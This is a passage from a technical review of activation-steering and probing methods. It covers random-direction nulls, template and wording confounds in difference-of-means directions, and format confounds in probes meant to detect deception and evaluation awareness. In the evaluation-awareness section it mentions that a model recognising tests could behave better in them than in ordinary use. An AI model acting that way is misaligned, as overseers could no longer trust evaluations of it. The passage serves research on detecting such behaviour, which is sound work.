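where g is the gradient of the score with respect to the activation, and F is the Fisher information matrix, which records how strongly the output probabilities respond to movement in each direction. Solving the first formula for c and substituting it into the second gives

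Δs ≈ √(2κ) × (v · g) / √(vᵀFv).

The length of v cancels when coefficients are chosen to match divergence. If vᵀFv is 4 for a steering direction of length 1 and 0.04 for a random direction of the same length, the random direction needs ten times the coefficient to reach the same divergence. A length-matched control would give both directions the same coefficient and make the random one look weak.

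Matching on KL is fairer, but the match depends on which neutral prompts and how many tokens are used. The formulas also hold only for small changes, so a comparison at one divergence may not hold at another.

### Three nulls for one steering direction

Luo and colleagues applied the method to a difference of means intended to reduce sycophancy, at layer 28 of Qwen3-14B. Their score was the logit of the non-sycophantic answer minus the logit of the sycophantic one, averaged over 128 questions. (Logits are the model's scores before it converts them to probabilities.) Steering raised this average by 4.23.

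They compared this effect with 320 directions from each of three nulls. The isotropic null uses random directions in the whole space. The top-eight null uses random directions within the span of the eight largest principal components. The sign-randomised null averages the differences dᵢ between the activations of each positive–negative pair, after flipping the sign of each difference with probability one half.

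| Null | 95th percentile of effects | Draws above 4.23 | Adjusted p | Standard deviation of cosines with the steering direction | Cosines of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 2.35 | 0 | 0.0094 | 0.014 | 0% |
| Top eight components | 3.84 | 0 | 0.0094 | 0.338 | 7.8% |
| Sign-randomised | 4.12 | 4 | 0.0156 | 0.577 | 25.3% |

Luo and colleagues had fixed a threshold of 0.01 in advance, to be applied after correcting for three nulls. The steering direction therefore passed against the isotropic and top-eight nulls but narrowly failed against the sign-randomised one. With two exceedances instead of four, it would have passed all three. An earlier screen with 100 draws per null could not have produced a pass at this threshold, because its smallest possible adjusted p-value for three nulls was about 0.03.

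They also required steering to work on the questions where it did worst. The seventh-lowest of the 128 effects was −1.5, and on this measure the steering direction failed the comparison with each of the three nulls. They had not established how often this part of the test would detect a real effect, so the failure is not evidence that the direction lacks a specific effect.

The cosines for the top-eight null show how far the steering direction is from a typical isotropic draw. If a random direction is drawn from an eight-dimensional space, its cosine with a fixed vector v has a standard deviation of |Pv|/(√8 |v|), where Pv is the projection of v onto that space. A standard deviation of 0.338 implies that the eight components contain about 91 per cent of the steering direction's squared length. An isotropic direction in this model's 5,120 dimensions would have 0.16 per cent there on average.

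### Why flipped directions stay close to the original

Flipping signs at random removes what the pairs have in common only in expectation, where the flipped average is zero. Any single flipped average is nonzero, and its direction can be very close to the original direction.

Let u be the unit vector along the original average and pᵢ = dᵢ · u the part of each pair's difference along it. The flipped average is

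v = (1/n) Σ εᵢdᵢ,

where each εᵢ is 1 or −1. Its component along u has mean 0 and standard deviation rms(pᵢ)/√n, where rms is the root mean square over pairs. Because the signs are independent, the cross terms in |v|² average to zero, so the length of v is about rms(|dᵢ|)/√n. Dividing one by the other gives

standard deviation of cos(v, u) ≈ A = rms(pᵢ) / rms(|dᵢ|).

The √n cancels. Suppose every pair's difference has a shared part of length 3 and a perpendicular part of length 4 that is unrelated across pairs. Then A is 3/5. With 100 pairs, the numbers of plus and minus signs typically differ by about ten, which leaves a shared part of length 0.3. The unrelated parts average to a length of about 0.4, so the cosine is 0.6 or −0.6. With 10,000 pairs, the two lengths fall to 0.03 and 0.04, and the cosine is the same. Matching on KL then scales the short vector back up.

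In the Qwen3-14B experiment, A was 0.606, close to the measured standard deviation of the cosines, 0.577. A variable spread evenly between −1 and 1 has the same standard deviation, and 25 per cent of its values would be above 0.5. Cosines between random directions in three-dimensional space have exactly this distribution, so for this comparison, flipping signs in 5,120 dimensions is about as effective at producing unrelated directions as drawing random directions in three dimensions. The four draws that beat the steering direction had cosines of 0.93, 0.87, 0.86 and 0.80 with it.

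Luo and colleagues simulated sign flips for 21 sets of activations from three datasets at seven layers each in two Qwen models. The standard deviation of the cosines ranged from 0.44 to 0.92. Its correlation with A was 0.98, and A's average error was 0.075. They recommend that researchers using a sign-randomised null publish A and the cosines, neither of which requires running the model again.

### A valid test that cannot tell directions apart

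A randomisation test is valid if it rarely gives a low p-value when the claimed relation is absent. A sign-flip test is valid only if, without the concept, the two orders within each pair would have been equally likely. The cosines between the flipped directions and the original affect which alternatives the test can distinguish from the original, but not whether the test is valid.

The difference is clearest when A is 1, meaning that every pair differs along the same line. Each flipped average then points along u or −u. After rescaling, about half of the draws are identical to the steering direction, so they have the same effect and p is about 0.5. The test is valid but can never pass in this case, even though the pairs agree as closely as possible.

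Flipping exactly half of the pairs avoids this problem. In the example with lengths 3 and 4, the shared parts cancel completely and the cosine falls to nearly 0. Luo and colleagues used these balanced flips in a separate experiment with 512 test items and 999 draws from each null. A direction for continuing English text in French passed all the tests in Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. A direction for removing toxic language passed in DeepSeek but not in Qwen.

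However, balanced flips exclude the original direction, which has no signs flipped. The p-value is therefore not exact, because an exact p-value requires that the real result could have been any of the draws. Balancing also excludes arrangements close to the original, which can make the test too easy to pass. None of the three passing results held up in a sensitivity analysis that allowed a slight departure from the assumed randomness.

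Validity was also uncertain in the sycophancy experiment because the positive answers all began with "No" and the negative answers with "Yes". The order within a pair would therefore have mattered even if the model had no representation of sycophancy, and a low p-value could have come from a direction for saying "No".

In another experiment, Luo and colleagues steered Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite on 64 facts, each with one prompt in which the user was wrong and another in which the user was right. They scored the answers in two ways, which gave four combinations of model and score. Steering improved the score in all four when the user was wrong, but lowered it in three when the user was right. In those three, steering seems to have made the model contradict the user instead of correcting errors, which a comparison with random directions would not have revealed.

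### How close does a direction have to be?

Luo and colleagues could reconstruct all 960 random directions, so they related each one's effect to its cosine with the steering direction. The table pools the three nulls and gives averages for groups of directions with similar cosines.

| Average cosine | Number of directions | Average effect | Share of steering direction's effect |
|---|---|---|---|
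| −0.88 | 31 | −3.40 | −80% |
| −0.49 | 60 | −0.70 | −17% |
| 0.00 | 374 | 1.23 | 29% |
| 0.12 | 53 | 2.31 | 54% |
| 0.30 | 82 | 3.07 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 63 | 3.60 | 85% |
| 0.69 | 55 | 3.84 | 91% |
| 0.90 | 26 | 4.13 | 97% |

The isotropic directions alone averaged 26.5 per cent of the full effect. If the effect were linear, they would average zero, because a direction and its opposite are equally likely to be drawn. A disturbance of this strength therefore tends to raise the score whatever its direction. The steering direction did more than disturb the model, since its opposite lowered the score by 3.90.

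Directions with a cosine of 0.30 with the steering direction share only 9 per cent of their squared length with it, yet they had 73 per cent of its effect. Their average effect also exceeded the 95th percentile of the isotropic null. Exceeding that threshold therefore shows that a direction has some useful component, but not that it is the right one.

Matching on KL may explain part of this. If the other 91 per cent of the squared length did nothing to the output, the matching procedure would raise the coefficient until the shared part reached its full strength, and the effect would be 100 per cent. The effect also levels off as alignment increases. When Luo and colleagues built directions with a chosen cosine to the gradient g, raising that cosine from 0.02 to 0.20 raised the effect only from 1.70 to 4.27. A constructed direction with a cosine of 0.20 slightly outperformed the steering direction,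 whose cosine with g was 0.15.

The table covers one behaviour, at one layer of one model, with one method of making directions. Luo and colleagues did the analysis after seeing the results of their main test, and they measured the cosines rather than setting them. The three nulls also differ in ways other than their cosines. However, the rank correlation between cosine and effect was 0.94 within the sign-randomised null alone, so pooling the nulls does not fully explain the relation. The relation may have a different shape in other models.

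### Results from other models

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) found in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* that specificity can differ sharply between models. They gave each model worked examples of a task with the answers scrambled, then added a vector computed from correctly matched examples. They expressed the effect as a share of the effect of copying in the activations from a correct prompt at every remaining layer.

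In Llama, the vector for English-to-Spanish translation scored 0.82, while other directions of the same length scored between −0.32 and 0.09. In Qwen, the vector for changing verbs from present to past scored 0.54, well above the 0.18 of a random direction but below other structured directions of the same length, which scored between 0.61 and 0.67. A random control alone would have made the Qwen vector look specific to its task.

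The vectors were also 26 times as long as the typical difference between the activations for scrambled and correct prompts in Llama, and 77 times as long in Qwen. Steering with vectors of that typical length had almost no effect. The longer vectors changed the answers without reproducing the state that a correct prompt creates at that layer.

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, tested difference-of-means directions for seven behaviours in four models. These directions raised the probability of the intended answer by an average of 0.124, while the average gains from random directions, directions from shuffled labels and KL-matched directions were all close to zero. The low average for shuffled labels is not very informative, because shuffling is as likely to produce a direction that points with the original as against it. The effects therefore largely cancel even if many of the directions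 are close to the original or its reverse. The relevant comparison is with the upper tail of the null, but Raj drew only 20 directions per null, too few for any single test to reach a p-value below 0.047.

Some protocols add controls that random vectors cannot provide. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) requires a direction for Paris to make Paris more likely relative to Tokyo, a direction for Tokyo to do the reverse, and random directions to do neither. A large advantage over random directions can also come from the prompt format. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) found this for the labels attached to answers.

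### Is there one right direction?

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that behaviour cannot reveal a unique steering direction, however good the controls. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the output logits with respect to the activation. Steering by αv changes the logits by approximately αJv. If some vector v₀ satisfies Jv₀ = 0, then

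J(v + v₀) = Jv,

so v and v + v₀ have the same effect. Any multiple of v₀ would do as well, which gives infinitely many equivalent steering vectors.

The argument requires a non-zero v₀ that satisfies Jv₀ = 0, and such a vector may not exist. A model has many more possible tokens than activation dimensions, so J can have full rank, in which case only the zero vector satisfies the equation. J also varies between prompts, and v₀ has to satisfy the equation for all of them. Venkatesh and Kurapath support the assumption by reporting a low effective rank, but they measure it on the covariance of activations from 200 prompts, which can have at most 199 non-zero eigenvalues in any model. They acknowledge that they did not verify the link between this covariance and J.

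The weaker conclusion that a single behavioural score can't identify a unique direction doesn't depend on v₀. It holds even if every change to the activation alters the logits. Researchers usually judge steering by one average score, which changes by about α(v · g). Adding any vector perpendicular to g leaves the score unchanged to a first approximation, and in 4,096 dimensions there are 4,095 independent directions perpendicular to g.

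Venkatesh and Kurapath tested their claim on five traits, including formality and truthfulness, in a Llama and a Qwen model. They computed a difference of means from 50 pairs of prompts, added a random unit vector perpendicular to it, and compared the outputs on 100 test prompts. Trait scores differed by an average of 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, below their cutoff of 0.2 for a negligible difference.

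This test may have changed v too little. The added vector had length 1, while v was an unscaled difference of means. If v had length 10, the addition would have turned it by less than 6 degrees, so similar outputs would be unsurprising.

In a separate test, Venkatesh and Kurapath gave the perpendicular vector the same length as v and measured the distance between logits. For formality in Llama, steering with v moved the logits by 119, and adding the perpendicular vector moved them by a further 64, so the perpendicular vector clearly did not satisfy Jv₀ = 0. They emphasise that 64 is less than 137, the distance between the logits after steering with v and after steering with an unrelated random vector. But if the random vector also moves the logits by 64, in a direction perpendicular to the shift from v, that distance should be about √(119² + 64²), or 135, so the perpendicular vector behaved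 like any other random vector.

They also compared v with the first principal component of the activations. For sentiment in Llama, the two had a cosine of −0.54, but the resulting trait scores differed by 0.19 standard deviations. This could mean that very different directions produce the same behaviour, or that neither had much effect on the score. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, directions with a cosine near −0.5 had a weak opposite effect.

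The experiments therefore don't establish that most directions are interchangeable, but the weaker conclusion still limits what can be inferred from successful steering. If the invented team added its deception direction and the model became more sycophantic, this would not necessarily be independent evidence of a shared mechanism. The deception and sycophancy directions already have a cosine of 0.45, and in Luo and colleagues' table, directions with a cosine of about 0.49 had 85 per cent of the full effect. The deception direction could steer sycophancy well through whatever the two directions share, even if that were only the role-play instruction.

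## How a template or a word gets into a direction

In the invented example, the team began the positive prompts in both datasets with the same role-play instruction and left it out of the negative prompts. The instruction changes the model's activations whether or not the model then deceives or flatters anyone. The difference of means contains every average difference between positive and negative prompts, so it includes the instruction's effect.

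### A shared template in algebra

Let a be the change that deception makes to the average activation, b the change that sycophancy makes, and t the change that the instruction makes. If the changes simply add up, the deception direction is a + t and the sycophancy direction is b + t. Now suppose that a, b and t are perpendicular, so the model represents the two concepts in unrelated ways. The only product left in (a + t) · (b + t) is t · t, which gives

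cos(a + t, b + t) = |t|² / √((|a|² + |t|²)(|b|² + |t|²)).

If all three have the same length, the cosine is 0.5. A shared neutral set also raises the cosine, but that effect comes from noise and shrinks as the set grows, whereas t does not.

A template can also hide a real relation. If the instruction appeared in the positive examples of one dataset and the negative examples of the other, the directions would be a + t and b − t, and their cosine would be −0.5. Even two directions for the same concept, a + t and a − t, would be perpendicular.

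A template can contribute to the direction without appearing in every positive. For example, a word that appears in 60 per cent of the positives and 20 per cent of the negatives contributes 0.4 times its full effect.

The same algebra produces false transfer. Let a, b and t each be three times as long as the standard deviation of the noise within a class, and let the noise be equal in all directions. Along the deception direction, the average sycophantic text scores higher than the average negative in its dataset by

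(b + t) · (a + t) / |a + t| = 9/√18 ≈ 2.12

noise standard deviations. By the binormal formula, the AUROC is Φ(2.12/√2), or 0.93. If the team removes the instruction from the sycophancy data, the two classes there differ only by b, which is perpendicular to a + t, and the AUROC falls to 0.5. The deception direction carries no information about sycophancy, and all of its apparent success came from the instruction.

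Slightly different lengths give both of the invented team's results. If a and b are each 3.4 noise standard deviations long and t is 3.1, the cosine is 0.45 and the AUROC is 0.93.

A probe can depend on the template even more than a difference of means does, because probes favour dimensions that vary little within a class. Fixed wording may affect every text in much the same way, while a concept shows more strongly in some texts than in others. If the noise along a and b is twice the noise along t, the cosine between the two probes rises to 0.94, while the cosine between the differences of means stays at 0.5. The false transfer AUROC is then 0.97 for the probe and 0.83 for the difference of means.

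*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) also favours the difference of means when the goal is to specify a concept. It models an activation as the sum of a wanted concept, an unwanted concept and noise. On Waterbirds, an image dataset in which the type of bird tends to go with the background, results improved steadily as the method moved from a probe towards a difference of means. But the difference of means still contains all of the unwanted concept if that concept always accompanies the wanted one.

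### Why more data and held-out tests miss it

Collecting more texts reduces the noise in a direction but leaves the template's contribution unchanged. The table continues the example with lengths of three, in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Each direction is the difference between the two class means, computed from the stated number of texts per class.

| Texts per class | Cosine of the two directions | AUROC, held-out deception data | AUROC, sycophancy data | AUROC, sycophancy data without instruction |
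|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.899 | 0.738 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.34 | 0.994 | 0.893 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.48 | 0.998 | 0.929 | 0.5 |
| Unlimited | 0.50 | 0.999 | 0.933 | 0.5 |

The false evidence a template creates gets stronger as the datasets grow. With 100 texts per class, noise keeps the cosine well below its limit, but with 10,000 the cosine is close to that limit. Split-half agreement is also high with 10,000, because both halves contain the same template.

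An ordinary held-out split doesn't reveal the problem either. It sets aside some of the texts at random, so the held-out positives begin with the same instruction as the training positives. The problem shows up only in the last column, for which the team has to change the prompts.

Agreement between individual pairs of texts can mislead in the same way. Braun and colleagues found that steering works better when the activation differences of the training pairs point in similar directions. A template that appears in every positive text adds the same t to every difference, which also makes their directions more similar.

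Comparing a direction with random ones does not control for the template either. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used 16 pairs of prompts to find a direction for whether a model is facing an evaluation or real use. The prompts in each pair set the same task and differ only in how they frame it. The study tested the direction on four separate datasets and compared it with directions drawn uniformly at random. That baseline controls for the small sample, as intended, but not for the wording of the framing.

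### Routes into a direction

The examples below show seven ways in which a direction meant to represent deception or falsehood could pick up something else.

| Route | Positive example | Negative example |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in one class | "You are playing a con artist. Where is Lyon?" | "Where is Lyon?" |
| Answer letter or position | The false answer is always option B | The true answer is always option A |
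| Prompt length | "Answer so that the customer never suspects the hidden fees." | "Answer honestly." |
| Genre | Chat message: "lol no, I never said that" | Encyclopedia entry: "The treaty ended the war." |
| Topic | Medicine: "Antibiotics cure flu." | Geography: "Lima is in Peru." |
| Keywords and inflections | "She lied about the money." | "She tells the truth about the money." |
| Token where activations are read | "Lima is in Chile, right?", read at the question mark | "Lima is in Peru.", read at the full stop |

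Deception research often uses an instruction to create the two classes. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), the model's response is the same factual statement in both classes, but the system prompt instructs the model to be honest in one and dishonest in the other. The probe learns to predict which prompt the model received. The researchers exclude the last five tokens of the response so that the probe can't detect whether the statement is true, and they argue that the probe must therefore use the model's representation of intent. But the probe could also use any trace of the prompt's wording, since only the prompt differs between the classes.

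Results from *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) fit this concern. Probes trained on spontaneous deception, which models produced without being told to, were almost perfectly accurate on instructed deception. Transfer was worse in the other direction. Probes trained on instructed deception did worse on spontaneous deception than probes trained on spontaneous deception, and they did no better than chance at distinguishing fabrication, omission and honesty.

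The algebra predicts an asymmetry of this kind. If a and t both have length three, a direction equal to a scores an AUROC of 0.98 on texts that differ by a + t, while the direction a + t scores 0.93 on texts that differ only by a. A longer t widens the gap. But models may also represent the two kinds of deception differently, so the asymmetry isn't proof of an effect of the instruction.

A direction that responds to an instruction may still be useful. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* suggests using such probes to flag models under deceptive instructions, even when their answers are correct. The same paper found that probes trained only on neutrally worded pairs learned shortcuts that failed after trivial changes in style, an example of the genre route.

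Answer words can confound a direction as much as answer letters can. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) evaluates eight earlier probes for truth, lies and deception, and finds that they differ most in their training data. One probe uses a single pair, the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered with "yes" and with "no", so it can't separate deception from the difference between those two words. Luo and colleagues' sycophancy data had many more pairs but the same weakness, because the answers were "No" and "Yes".

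Length can dominate a direction without anyone intending it, as it did in one model's "sentiment" direction for Yoruba.

Keywords are hard to avoid when a single word carries the concept. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) includes instructions for an AI agent that builds concept directions on request. The agent writes pairs of sentences that are identical except for the word carrying the concept, and reads the activations at that word. Subtracting the activations within each pair cancels the effect of the rest of the sentence, but the difference still reflects which words were used. Averaging over many different words tends to remove what is peculiar to each, but anything the positive words share remains, including an ending such as "-ed".

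Word identity and inflection are separate sources of leakage. "Walk" and "walked" share a meaning, and "walked" and "jumped" share a grammatical form. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) trained classifiers for both properties at every layer of 25 models. A deception dataset with positive examples in the past tense and negative ones in the present would mix tense into the direction even if no word appeared twice.

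Reading activations at a token that is the same in every prompt keeps that token's identity out of the direction, but not information from earlier tokens, which attention passes forward. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, studied how a Qwen model chooses between short-term and long-term options. At the marker that ends the user's turn, the activations for the two preferences overlapped heavily. Three tokens later, at the word "assistant", they were clearly separate. Both tokens are part of the chat format and don't vary with the choice, so a direction can change a great deal between positions even when the token at each position is the same in every prompt.

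Methods that find directions without labels are particularly likely to pick up a template or a word instead of the intended concept. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested several of these methods, including one that takes the first principal component of the activation differences, on pairs made by adding a positive or a negative token to the same prompt. Most found the most salient feature in the data instead of the one specified in the prompt. When a labelled difference of means would mix the concept with the template, an unsupervised method may capture almost only the template.

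### Steering bias in balanced data

Researchers can balance the answer letters so that A and B mark the positive answer equally often. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) did this for 40 datasets in *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, using chat models from the Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5 families. A typical prompt asks whether the model would say a certain statement and offers two options, such as "(A): No" and "(B): Yes". The researchers randomised the letters, and also "Yes" and "No" where those were the answers, then read the activations at the option letter and took the difference of means.

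They define a question's steerability as the slope of the logit difference (positive letter minus negative letter) against the steering coefficient. Steerability still depended on which letter was positive. The models were easier to steer on a dataset about accepting a change to a neutral goal when the positive answer was B, and on one about self-awareness when it was A. They also tended to be easier to steer towards "Yes" than "No". In some datasets, letters and answer words explained much of the variation in steerability between questions.

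This kind of bias can reverse the effect of steering. Suppose a direction raises the positive answer by 1 logit relative to the negative one because it encodes the behaviour, and also raises B by 1.2 logits relative to A, regardless of which answer is positive. Steering then raises the positive answer by 2.2 logits when that answer is B, but lowers it by 0.2 when it is A. In many of the least steerable datasets, steering moved the model away from the positive answer on almost half of the questions, although much of the variation in its effect remained unexplained.

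Tan and colleagues suspect that the directions encode spurious factors instead of the intended behaviour. The simplest version of this explanation, a direction of the form a + t, doesn't fit balanced data, because the letter contributes t to half of the differences and −t to the other half, and these cancel. But the remaining a may not be perpendicular to the difference between the letters, so it may still favour B over A. Later layers may also react differently to the same added vector depending on the position of the positive answer. Balanced training data therefore don't guarantee a balanced result, and a researcher has to measure the effect separately for each letter.

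### How long wording persists

Researchers could avoid lexical leaks by choosing a later layer if the wording of a text faded from the activations after a few layers. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, tested whether it fades in Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models and in two sentence-embedding models. At each layer, they trained a linear probe to recover the input token from its own activation.

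Accuracy was high in the earliest layers, fell to its lowest around the middle of the network, partly recovered, and then dropped again near the output. A later layer can therefore contain more accessible information about the exact word than an earlier one.

The researchers also tested whether activations depend on meaning or wording, using sets of three sentences. One set starts with "A child holds a spoon and looks at a cupcake." The paraphrase is "The child looks at a cupcake while holding a spoon", and the distractor is "A child looks at a spoon and holds a cupcake." A layer passes if its activations for the original and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor's.

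Failures occurred throughout the network, most often in the middle layers and less often in the later ones. The probes also had the most trouble recovering the token in the middle layers, at about 40 to 60 per cent of the model's depth. So even if a probe can't decode a word at some layer, similarity there may still depend on wording. Researchers often take directions from around this depth. Tan and colleagues, for example, steered their Llama model at layer 13 of 32.

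Training for semantic similarity reduced the problem but did not remove it. The embedding models were nearly perfect when the distractor named a different person or place, but did poorly when it changed only an attribute or a relation, as in the spoon and cupcake example.

These tests compare the activations of whole sentences, whereas a difference of means cancels any wording that both classes share equally. The tests show that wording could enter a direction at every depth, but not how much of it any given direction contains.

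Shared wording also affected an intervention on a model's weights. Rizwan and colleagues edited individual facts in a model and asked it about unrelated facts. The most likely next token changed for 56.6 per cent of prompts that resembled the edit in wording, compared with 49.3 per cent of prompts that did not.

### A planted topic

In most datasets, nobody knows how much of a direction comes from an unwanted source. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, deliberately introduced such a source so they could measure it. They took ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark, and sorted the instructions into five topics by clustering their activations. They built two datasets of equal size, one with the natural mix of topics and one with about 90 per cent of its examples drawn from a single topic.

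The basic direction for a concept was its average activation minus the average of all the class averages. With the skewed data, this direction had a cosine of 0.849 with the direction of the planted topic, so the topic made up 72 per cent of its squared length. If the directions for two unrelated concepts each contained this much of the same topic and had nothing else in common, their cosine would be 0.72.

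The proposed filter looks for directions along which the target concept's activations lie far from the overall average while those of the other classes stay close to it. For each class c, let S_c be the average of (x − m)(x − m)ᵀ over its activations, where m is the average of the class averages. The filter computes

A = S_target − r × (average S_c of the other classes),

where r sets how strongly it penalises variation in the other classes. It keeps the leading eigenvectors of A and projects the original direction onto the space they span. This requires concept labels but no topic labels. For comparison, the researchers also used the topic labels to remove the topic direction exactly.

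| Direction from skewed data | Cosine with planted topic | Steering score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 0.849 | 0.306 |
| Filtered | 0.071 | 0.543 |
| Topic removed exactly | 0 | 0.583 |

The score combines how well the output expresses the concept, follows the instruction and reads as fluent text. The unfiltered direction scored 0.565 with the natural mix of topics, so the skew lowered its score by 46 per cent. The filtered direction kept 88 per cent of its own score. The filter removed nearly all of the topic but left a direction that steered well, which a low cosine alone would not have shown.

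The size of the leak may not be typical, because the researchers defined the topics by clustering activations and so planted something that the activations were already known to distinguish. But they also found signs of contamination without planting anything. In Qwen3-8B, the vocabulary words that best matched a difference of means for date-related programming were "negotiations", "conditions" and "interests". After filtering, the best matches were pieces of code for handling dates.

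The filter can remove an irrelevant topic when the other classes also vary along it, but it can't remove a template this way if the template appears only with the target concept. If the invented team applied the filter to deceptive texts that all began with the role-play instruction, and no other class contained that instruction, the filter would keep t as part of deception.

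## Tests that change the template and keep the concept

To separate a concept from a template that always accompanies it, researchers need new prompts in which one appears without the other. They can hold out whole templates, rewrite the same content in another template, or pair each value of the concept with each template.

### Three designs

A researcher with ten templates can compute a direction from nine of them and test it on the tenth. If the direction works there, it doesn't depend on wording found only in those nine. It may still depend on something all ten share, such as a multiple-choice layout. The number of held-out templates matters more than the number of texts, because a thousand texts in one new template test only one template. If a worthless direction has an even chance of seeming to work on each new template, it will seem to work on five out of five about 3 per cent of the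 time.

Rewriting puts the same content into another template, for example by turning a user's question about France into a question with four lettered options. The change in a text's score after rewriting measures the effect of the template. But rewriting can change more than the template, and may even remove the concept. If the invented team deleted the role-play instruction from its deceptive prompts, the model might stop deceiving, and the prompts would no longer be positive examples of deception.

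A crossed design fills all four cells of a table, so that texts with and without the concept appear both with and without the template. With a for the concept's effect and t for the template's, as before, the four cell averages are m, m + a, m + t and m + a + t if the effects add up. Comparing only the last cell with the first gives a + t. With equally large cells, comparing all texts that have the concept with all that lack it gives

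(m + a + t/2) − (m + t/2) = a,

so the template cancels. The same four averages show whether the effects really add up. If they do, the sum of the first and last averages equals the sum of the other two. If they don't, the concept shifts activations differently in the two templates, and no single direction describes it fully.

The cancellation works only if the cells differ in nothing else. Researchers often fill the cells from different datasets that also differ in topic, length and style, so the design no longer isolates the concept.

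### Irrelevant words and unsupervised probes

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Farquhar and colleagues added irrelevant features to prompts and found that an unsupervised truth probe detected those features instead of truth. The probe is trained on two versions of each question, one answered "yes" and one answered "no", without labels for which answer is right. Training requires only that the probe's two outputs add up to 1 and that neither is close to 0.5.

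Suppose half the questions contain an irrelevant word. A probe could output 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no" when the word is present, and the reverse when it is absent. This probe meets both requirements perfectly but contains no information about truth. A supervised probe would gain nothing from the word, because it appears equally often with true and false answers. Balancing an irrelevant feature across the classes therefore helps protect a supervised direction but not an unsupervised one.

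### Evaluation prompts and benchmark format

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell whether someone is testing it or using it. It matters because a model that recognises tests could behave better in them than in ordinary use. Researchers look for evaluation awareness by training probes to separate benchmark questions from real users' messages. But benchmark questions also have a distinctive format, often with lettered options.

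Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct prompts in every combination of context (evaluation or deployment) and format (benchmark or conversational). The evaluation prompts in benchmark format were questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, which test general knowledge, science and arithmetic. The evaluation prompts in conversational format were the first turns of dialogues from MuTual, a dataset that tests reasoning about conversations. The deployment prompts in conversational format were users' opening messages from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot transcripts. For the deployment prompts in benchmark format, another model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrote ShareGPT messages as benchmark questions.

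The benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters, compared with 113 for the ShareGPT messages. To stop a probe from using length, Devbunova divided the benchmark lengths into 30 bins and drew the same number of ShareGPT messages from each bin. This gave 1,076 prompts of each kind with similar lengths.

The standard probe was a logistic regression on last-token activations, trained only on benchmark questions and ordinary user messages. A second probe was trained on data from all four cells. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe labelled as evaluation at layer 24.

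| Cell | Source | Standard probe | Four-cell probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation, benchmark format | MMLU, ARC, GSM8K | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Evaluation, conversational | MuTual | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Deployment, conversational | ShareGPT | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Deployment, benchmark format | Rewritten ShareGPT | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe followed the format in all four cells, and the result barely changed with depth. At the other layers in Devbunova's table, from 8 to 31, it labelled between 94.3 and 94.6 per cent of the rewritten messages as evaluation.

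Two further rewrites tested whether formal language could explain this, and on its own it had almost no effect. When DeepSeek-V3 made the user messages formal and impersonal but left out the benchmark format, the probe labelled about 0 per cent of them as evaluation. Using the benchmark format as well raised the share to 88 to 91 per cent.

Errors in the rewrites would have made the effect of the format look much smaller if left in. DeepSeek-V3 sometimes filled in an answer despite instructions not to, and before Devbunova removed these answers, the probe labelled only 55 to 70 per cent of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluation.

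### What the four-cell probe learned

The 94.5 and 7.2 per cent figures come from different kinds of test, so the improvement does not by itself show that the four-cell probe fixed the problem. The standard probe was not trained on any rewritten ShareGPT messages or MuTual dialogues. The four-cell probe was trained on 80 per cent of the pooled data and tested on the remaining 20 per cent, so every test prompt came from a source that was also in its training data.

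All the conversational evaluation prompts came from MuTual, so the four-cell probe may have learned to recognise the datasets, and its 100 per cent may mean only that MuTual is easy to recognise. The standard probe's 0 per cent may be a sensible answer, because the opening turn of a dialogue contains little to suggest a test without the question that follows. Devbunova describes the conversational evaluation cell as an approximation.

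Length could also have helped distinguish evaluation prompts from deployment prompts, because the evaluation prompts tended to be shorter in both formats. Devbunova did not match the lengths of the MuTual turns and the user messages, and the MuTual turns were shorter. The rewritten messages were slightly longer than the real benchmark questions. DeepSeek-V3 wrote all the benchmark-format deployment prompts and none of the real benchmark questions, so its style was another available cue.

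Devbunova's results include a test of this suspicion. Neither probe labelled any of 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench as evaluation. These safety benchmarks consist mostly of harmful requests and don't have the layout of an exam. "Deployment" is arguably a reasonable label for the requests, since they resemble real misuse. But the four-cell probe labelled all the MuTual turns as evaluation, and those resemble real conversation at least as closely. One obvious difference is that MuTual was in the probe's training data.

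A control on the existing activations could show how easily a probe can exploit differences between the datasets. The four cells divide into two pairs by context, by format, or in a meaningless way that groups benchmark-format evaluation with conversational deployment. If context and format had additive effects, the four averages would form a parallelogram, and no linear probe could separate one pair of opposite corners from the other. A probe that did well on the meaningless division would therefore be using features specific to individual datasets, and high accuracy on the division by context would then be weak evidence that a probe detects context.

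A new cell could test the probe itself. DeepSeek-V3, which rewrote casual messages as benchmark questions, could also rewrite the benchmark questions as casual messages, and the researcher would keep all of them out of training. A probe that had learned only to recognise MuTual should not label them as evaluation. A high score could still mean that the probe recognised exam topics, so a second cell could contain opening turns from everyday dialogues that nobody collected for a test. If the probe labelled those as evaluation, it would have learned the style of MuTual's dialogues.

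### Is format an artefact or evidence?

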